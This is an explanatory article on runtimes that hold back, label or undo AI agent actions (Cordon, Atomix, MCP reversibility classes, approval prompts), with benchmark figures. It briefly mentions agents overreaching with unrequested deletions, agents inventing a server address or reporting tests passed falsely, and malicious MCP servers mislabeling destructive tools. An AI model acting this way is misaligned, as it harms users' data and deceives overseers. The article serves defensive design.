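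For a shell command, Cordon copies the project into a temporary folder, runs the command there and records which files the command created, changed or deleted. If `make package` deletes the source folder, the deletion appears among the pending changes. Copying makes commands slower to start in large projects.

Cordon gives commands no network access by default, which would have stopped the `curl` request in the PocketOS case. If a tool needs the network, Cordon restricts it to a list of allowed hosts and records its connections. The outbox covers only actions the agent takes through its tools, not requests sent from inside a running command.

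Cordon logs whether each outgoing action is waiting, sent or cancelled. Suppose it sends the $50 charge and crashes before the payment processor replies. After the restart, the log records that the charge was sent but not whether it succeeded. Cordon resends the charge only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for someone to resolve. Like AWS's at-most-once setting, this avoids a duplicate charge but can leave a payment missing.

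### How Cordon performed

Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted failures, in 15 trials without a language model. In each trial, a script carried out a bad step, undid it and checked whether the task could resume.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left in the files | Resume checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
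| `git reset` | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset`, then `git clean` | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left new, untracked files behind. Adding `git clean` removed them, but Git still didn't restore file permissions that one of the scripts had changed. Cordon's rollback is fast because Cordon does most of the work beforehand and then only has to discard the shadow copy. Including the failed step and the resume check, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and the Git methods took 100 to 111. Both are fast enough for a developer, so the resume checks matter more than the speed.

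The researchers also built 45 risky workflows, such as a helper command that secretly changes an SSH configuration file and a cleanup that deletes too many files. Without protection, the harmful action took effect in all 45. Adapters based on existing defenses, such as sandbox rules and output filters, prevented 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the fact. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

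That perfect score is weak evidence of how often Cordon would catch mistakes in ordinary work. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and they also wrote the adapters for the competing defenses. A system that blocked everything would also have scored 45, but results on harmless tasks from subsets of two standard benchmarks indicate that Cordon doesn't do this. On τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, the agent completed 90% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, it completed all of them either way.

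Cordon's rules also can't establish that an action is correct. If the agent prepares a $500 charge instead of a $50 one, to the correct customer and through an approved payment service, the charge may not break any rule, so someone who knows the order has to catch the error.

### How Atomix decides when to release an action

Even a correct action can take effect at the wrong time when several agents work on the same data. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), describes a runtime that releases an action only after all earlier work on the same resources has finished.

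Atomix gives each transaction a number that fixes its place in the sequence. It records which resources the agent reads or changes, such as a particular order or mailbox. When the agent's calls have finished, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction so that nothing more can be added to it. Atomix also keeps a number for each resource, called its frontier. If a mailbox's frontier is 8, every transaction numbered below 8 that touches the mailbox has finished. A sealed transaction can commit only when the frontier of every resource it touches has reached the transaction's number.

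Suppose agent A is cancelling order 1042 in transaction 7. In transaction 8, agent B has read the same order and prepared an email telling the customer it will ship tomorrow, and B finishes before A.

| Event | Frontier of the order | Version of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B asks to commit | 7 | 3 | B has to wait, because it needs a frontier of 8 |
| A commits the cancellation | 7 | 4 | The order is cancelled |
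| The coordinating program records that A has finished | 8 | 4 | Atomix considers B again |
| Atomix compares versions | 8 | 4 | B read version 3, so Atomix discards the email and has B start again |

Neither check would have been enough alone. Comparing versions would have let B's email go out just before the cancellation, because the order was still at version 3 when B first asked to commit. The frontier would have released the email after A had finished.

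Both checks depend on everyone using Atomix. If the customer cancels the order on the shop's website, and the website doesn't go through Atomix, the version Atomix keeps for the order doesn't change. Planarian has the same weakness when a colleague edits a row directly.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the release rule on tasks that prepared an email and then had to be abandoned, for instance because a tool failed or the data had changed. The correct outcome was for the email to remain unsent.

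| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labeled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix also released all 500 emails in a control test where they should have gone out. Two other methods sent no unwanted emails either, but needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix.

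In another test, GPT-4.1 worked on retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. The agent finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects with Atomix, 16 with checkpoint restoration, and at most two with any of the other methods. The same agent completed only six of ten tasks when nothing failed, so the model's limits probably explain most of the tasks it left unfinished with Atomix.

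When four agents made conflicting changes to the same order, ordinary execution produced about five conflicts per run, while Atomix produced none in 100 runs. But Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In a separate test, it committed all 22 invalid actions. When the researchers added their own check, it stopped all 22.

### When the agent needs a real reply

A runtime can easily hold back an action if the agent doesn't need its result. An email, for example, can wait in the outbox while the agent keeps working. But suppose the agent requests a test server from a cloud provider so that it can install the shop's software and run the tests. It needs the server's address to continue. If the runtime holds the request back, it can return only a message that the request is queued, and the agent has no server to connect to. If the model mistakes this message for success, it may even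 invent an address or report that the tests passed.

Atomix avoids this by running reversible actions immediately. In the paper's travel example, the agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and receives real confirmations from the providers. Atomix holds back only the confirmation email to the traveler. If the trip falls through, it cancels the bookings in reverse order. Atomix could also create the test server immediately, since the provider can delete it later, at the cost of a few minutes' rent. But this approach brings back the weaknesses of compensating actions, such as cancellations that fail or cost money.

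As a middle course, some services let the agent reserve something first and confirm or release it later. Many payment processors, for example, can reserve $50 on a card and collect it later. The agent finds out immediately if the bank declines the card, and the shop can still release the money without issuing a refund.

The hardest case is an irreversible action that produces information the agent needs. If the agent must email a supplier for a price, holding the email delays the whole task. A person can approve the email partway through, and the agent can continue once it has the answer. This is a sensible compromise, but the email goes out before anyone has checked the finished task.

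The situation can also change while an action waits. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to promote a data snapshot because the snapshot has passed validation. Before the action runs, someone may add a harmless audit note, or the snapshot may fail a new validation. Only the failed validation is a reason to stop, but either change raises the snapshot's version number, so a runtime that compares versions stops the action in both cases. Checking the validation status would distinguish the two, but a developer has to write such a condition for each kind of action.

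An approved action can also produce a result the user did not approve. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, which compares the resulting data with the approved outcome before the agent continues. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault. This check can keep an error from spreading to the next step, but it runs after the action, so it cannot take back an email that has already been sent.

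### Labels for what can be undone

Atomix releases an email too early if someone has labeled it reversible, which led to 300 unwanted emails in its test. A runtime that treats actions differently depending on whether they can be undone therefore needs reliable labels. Waghmare and Sufi's registry provides draft labels for tools on 20 MCP servers, using their scale from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

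The classifier also considers a call's arguments. For example, if a file tool can both preview and make edits, a preview gets a lower class than an edit. Unrecognized calls count as R4. By default, the accompanying gate prompts the user about R2, R3 and R4 calls and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the agent's existing permission rules.

A developer can lower a tool to R1 by having the system save the old state before each call. If saving fails, the higher class applies again. The classifier only checks that the system reported a successful save, so the developer still has to supply the backup and a working way to restore it.

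Shell commands are as hard to label as to checkpoint, because their text may not show what they do. A cautious label for a shell tool is therefore R4.

The registry's labels are least dependable for tools it rates R1, meaning restorable, which is also where errors matter most. Of the 31 sampled tools with that rating, Sufi's review left only one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. By contrast, 30 of the 34 tools that the registry put in R4 stayed there. Under the default policy, the gate would have let calls to all 30 of the reclassified R1 tools through without adding its own confirmation prompt. The new ratings aren't a reliable standard either, since most began as an AI system's suggestions. Still, a developer should test an R1 label before letting an agent rely on it.

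### What MCP's hints leave out

MCP has its own labels, four hints that a server can attach to each tool. The standard sets cautious defaults for tools without them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether a change can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
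| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside systems or people | Yes |

None of the hints indicates whether another action can reverse the call. Sending an email only adds a message, so a server could reasonably mark the call as not destructive, even though nobody can recall the email. Moving a file to the trash takes it out of its folder, but the user can put it back. Deleting a file is idempotent because repeating the call does no further harm, but the file is still gone. The hints also can't record a deadline, a cancellation fee or the permission needed to undo an action.

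Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their own classes, and the result differed from the registry for 118 of them. No combination of hints produced R2, the class for actions with a known remedy such as a refund. For 20 tools, the hints would have let a call through where the registry required asking first, and for 41 the reverse was true. The registry has errors of its own, so these figures don't establish which system is right.

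A hint is also only a claim by the server. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files, so under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), agent developers should not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Many servers provide no hints. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts, where they might have helped users decide.

### When restoring the old state erases later work

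Even when a label such as "restorable" is accurate, restoring the data can erase changes someone has made since. This happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole saved file. They also tried a three-way merge and a simpler safeguard, which restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. The simpler safeguard never erased later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone else had edited the file.

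They found similar problems in Git and in SQLite databases.

| The agent's action | Someone's later action | Result of a simple undo | Result with a check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a commit | Adds another commit | Removes the later commit from the branch and keeps the agent's | Stops and keeps both commits |
| Creates a table | Adds a row to it | Deletes the table and the new row | Stops and keeps both |

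In the Git case, the undo command moved the branch back by one commit. The colleague had committed after the agent, so this removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The colleague's file remained on disk, so the work was recoverable. In the SQLite case, the database afterwards looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that only compared it with the original would have reported a perfect restore.

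For changes to existing rows, the researchers' undo wrote the old value back only if the row still contained the agent's value. If someone had changed the row in the meantime, the undo matched no row and left the later value in place. Planarian would need the same kind of check to protect the colleague's discount on Cleo's invoice.

Undo also failed in a few cases even with no second writer. If the agent's commit completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. A `ROLLBACK` command did nothing after a SQLite tool changed some data, because the tool had already committed the change. The tests covered 16 scenarios with two versions of the text in each, and nobody edited anything between the check and the restore. A real system would have to prevent such edits by locking the data or combining the check and restore into one operation.

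Holding changes back avoids much of this, because an aborted change never reaches the shared file, so there is nothing to restore. The problem can return at commit if a colleague edits `app.py` while the agent's version waits in the shadow copy, because copying that version over the real file erases the colleague's edit. Before copying, a runtime should compare the real file with the version the agent started from. If they differ, it should merge the changes or prompt the user.

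### What approvals cost and what they protect

Labels might reduce interruptions, since the gate can skip questions about restorable actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by applying different policies to 1,209 recorded agent runs without an attack and to 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action.

| Policy | Questions in the ordinary runs | Harmful actions that triggered a question |
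|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask according to the reversibility classes and what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The classes caught 11 more attacks than asking about every write did, but they didn't reduce the number of questions. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, 651 would have been interrupted at least once. Catching those 11 attacks depended on treating a web request as a possible way to leak data, and without that rule the classes did no better.

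Asking for confirmation also doesn't prevent harm if the user approves the harmful action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked only 59.6% of the unrequested ones, and 12 of 34 allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old timesheet. In another group, an AI reviewer automatically approved eight harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. This group still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Asking fewer and better-chosen questions therefore isn't enough, although people may be more careful with their own files than in an 11-minute simulation.

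*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. A third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. The paper also cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests. A high approval rate is expected if most requests are harmless, but approving so many also trains people to click without reading.

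In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an uninformative approval request contributed to the reported problem, typically by showing a command without its effect on files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that the only alternative to prompts in these products is often a language model that decides for the user, who has little control over how it decides.

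A runtime that holds actions back until the end of a task can show the user the list of changed files and the text of the email when it asks for approval, so the user can judge results instead of predicting them from a command. In Cordon's tests with every request approved, the 45 risky workflows needed an average of one approval each. Including the wait for approval, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. When the risky actions were rejected, tasks took 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped earlier.

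If users review everything only at the end, they may approve a long list just as carelessly, and an early mistake can make hours of later work useless. Salerno and colleagues mention a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at intermediate points. The best use of a user's attention is probably a short question about each irreversible action, with the recipient or amount and a warning that it cannot be undone. Local file changes can wait for a review at the end, and running routine commands in a sandbox can remove the need to ask about them. Anthropic reports that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

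### The sample session with actions held back

Here the developer routes the database, mail and payment tools through a runtime that combines Cordon's shadow copy and outbox with Waghmare and Sufi's classes. The developer aborts at the end.

| Effect | Likely class | While the agent works | After an abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `app.py` | R1, if the system saves a copy first | Changed in the shadow copy | Original unchanged |
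| 2. File changed by `sed -i` | R4 by default, as a shell command | Changed in the shadow copy | Original unchanged |
| 3. Ignored data file deleted by `rm` | R4 by default, as a shell command | Deleted from the shadow copy | Original unchanged |
| 4. Settings file in the home directory | R1, if the agent uses the edit tool and the system saves a copy first | Changed in the shadow copy, if it covers the home directory | Original unchanged, if the shadow copy covers it |
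| 5. Development server | R4 by default, as a shell command | Runs | The developer may have to stop it |
| 6. Rows in the hosted database | R4, unless the system saves them first | Deletion waits in the outbox | Rows never deleted |
| 7. Email | R4 | Waits in the outbox | Never sent |
| 8. Card charge | R2, if a refund is available at a known cost | Waits in the outbox | Never made |

With the labels alone, the gate would interrupt the developer at least six times. The shadow copy makes the questions about `sed` and `rm` unnecessary, because neither command can affect the real files before the commit. The three waiting actions then most deserve the developer's attention.

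If the runtime holds back a deletion, the agent will still find the rows when it queries the table, and it may treat the deletion as failed and try again. Giving the agent a separate branch of the database solves this, because the deletion takes effect on the branch. The developer can then inspect the result before running the same deletion on the live data.

If the developer commits instead, Atomix releases the held actions in the order the agent requested them, so the email would go out before the charge. If the bank then declined the card, the customer would have an email about a payment that never happened. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no runtime can make actions in two unrelated services succeed or fail together, and Atomix only reports which action succeeded and which failed. The developer should therefore have the agent request the charge first and prepare the email only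 once the processor confirms the payment. If the email then fails, the shop can send it later.
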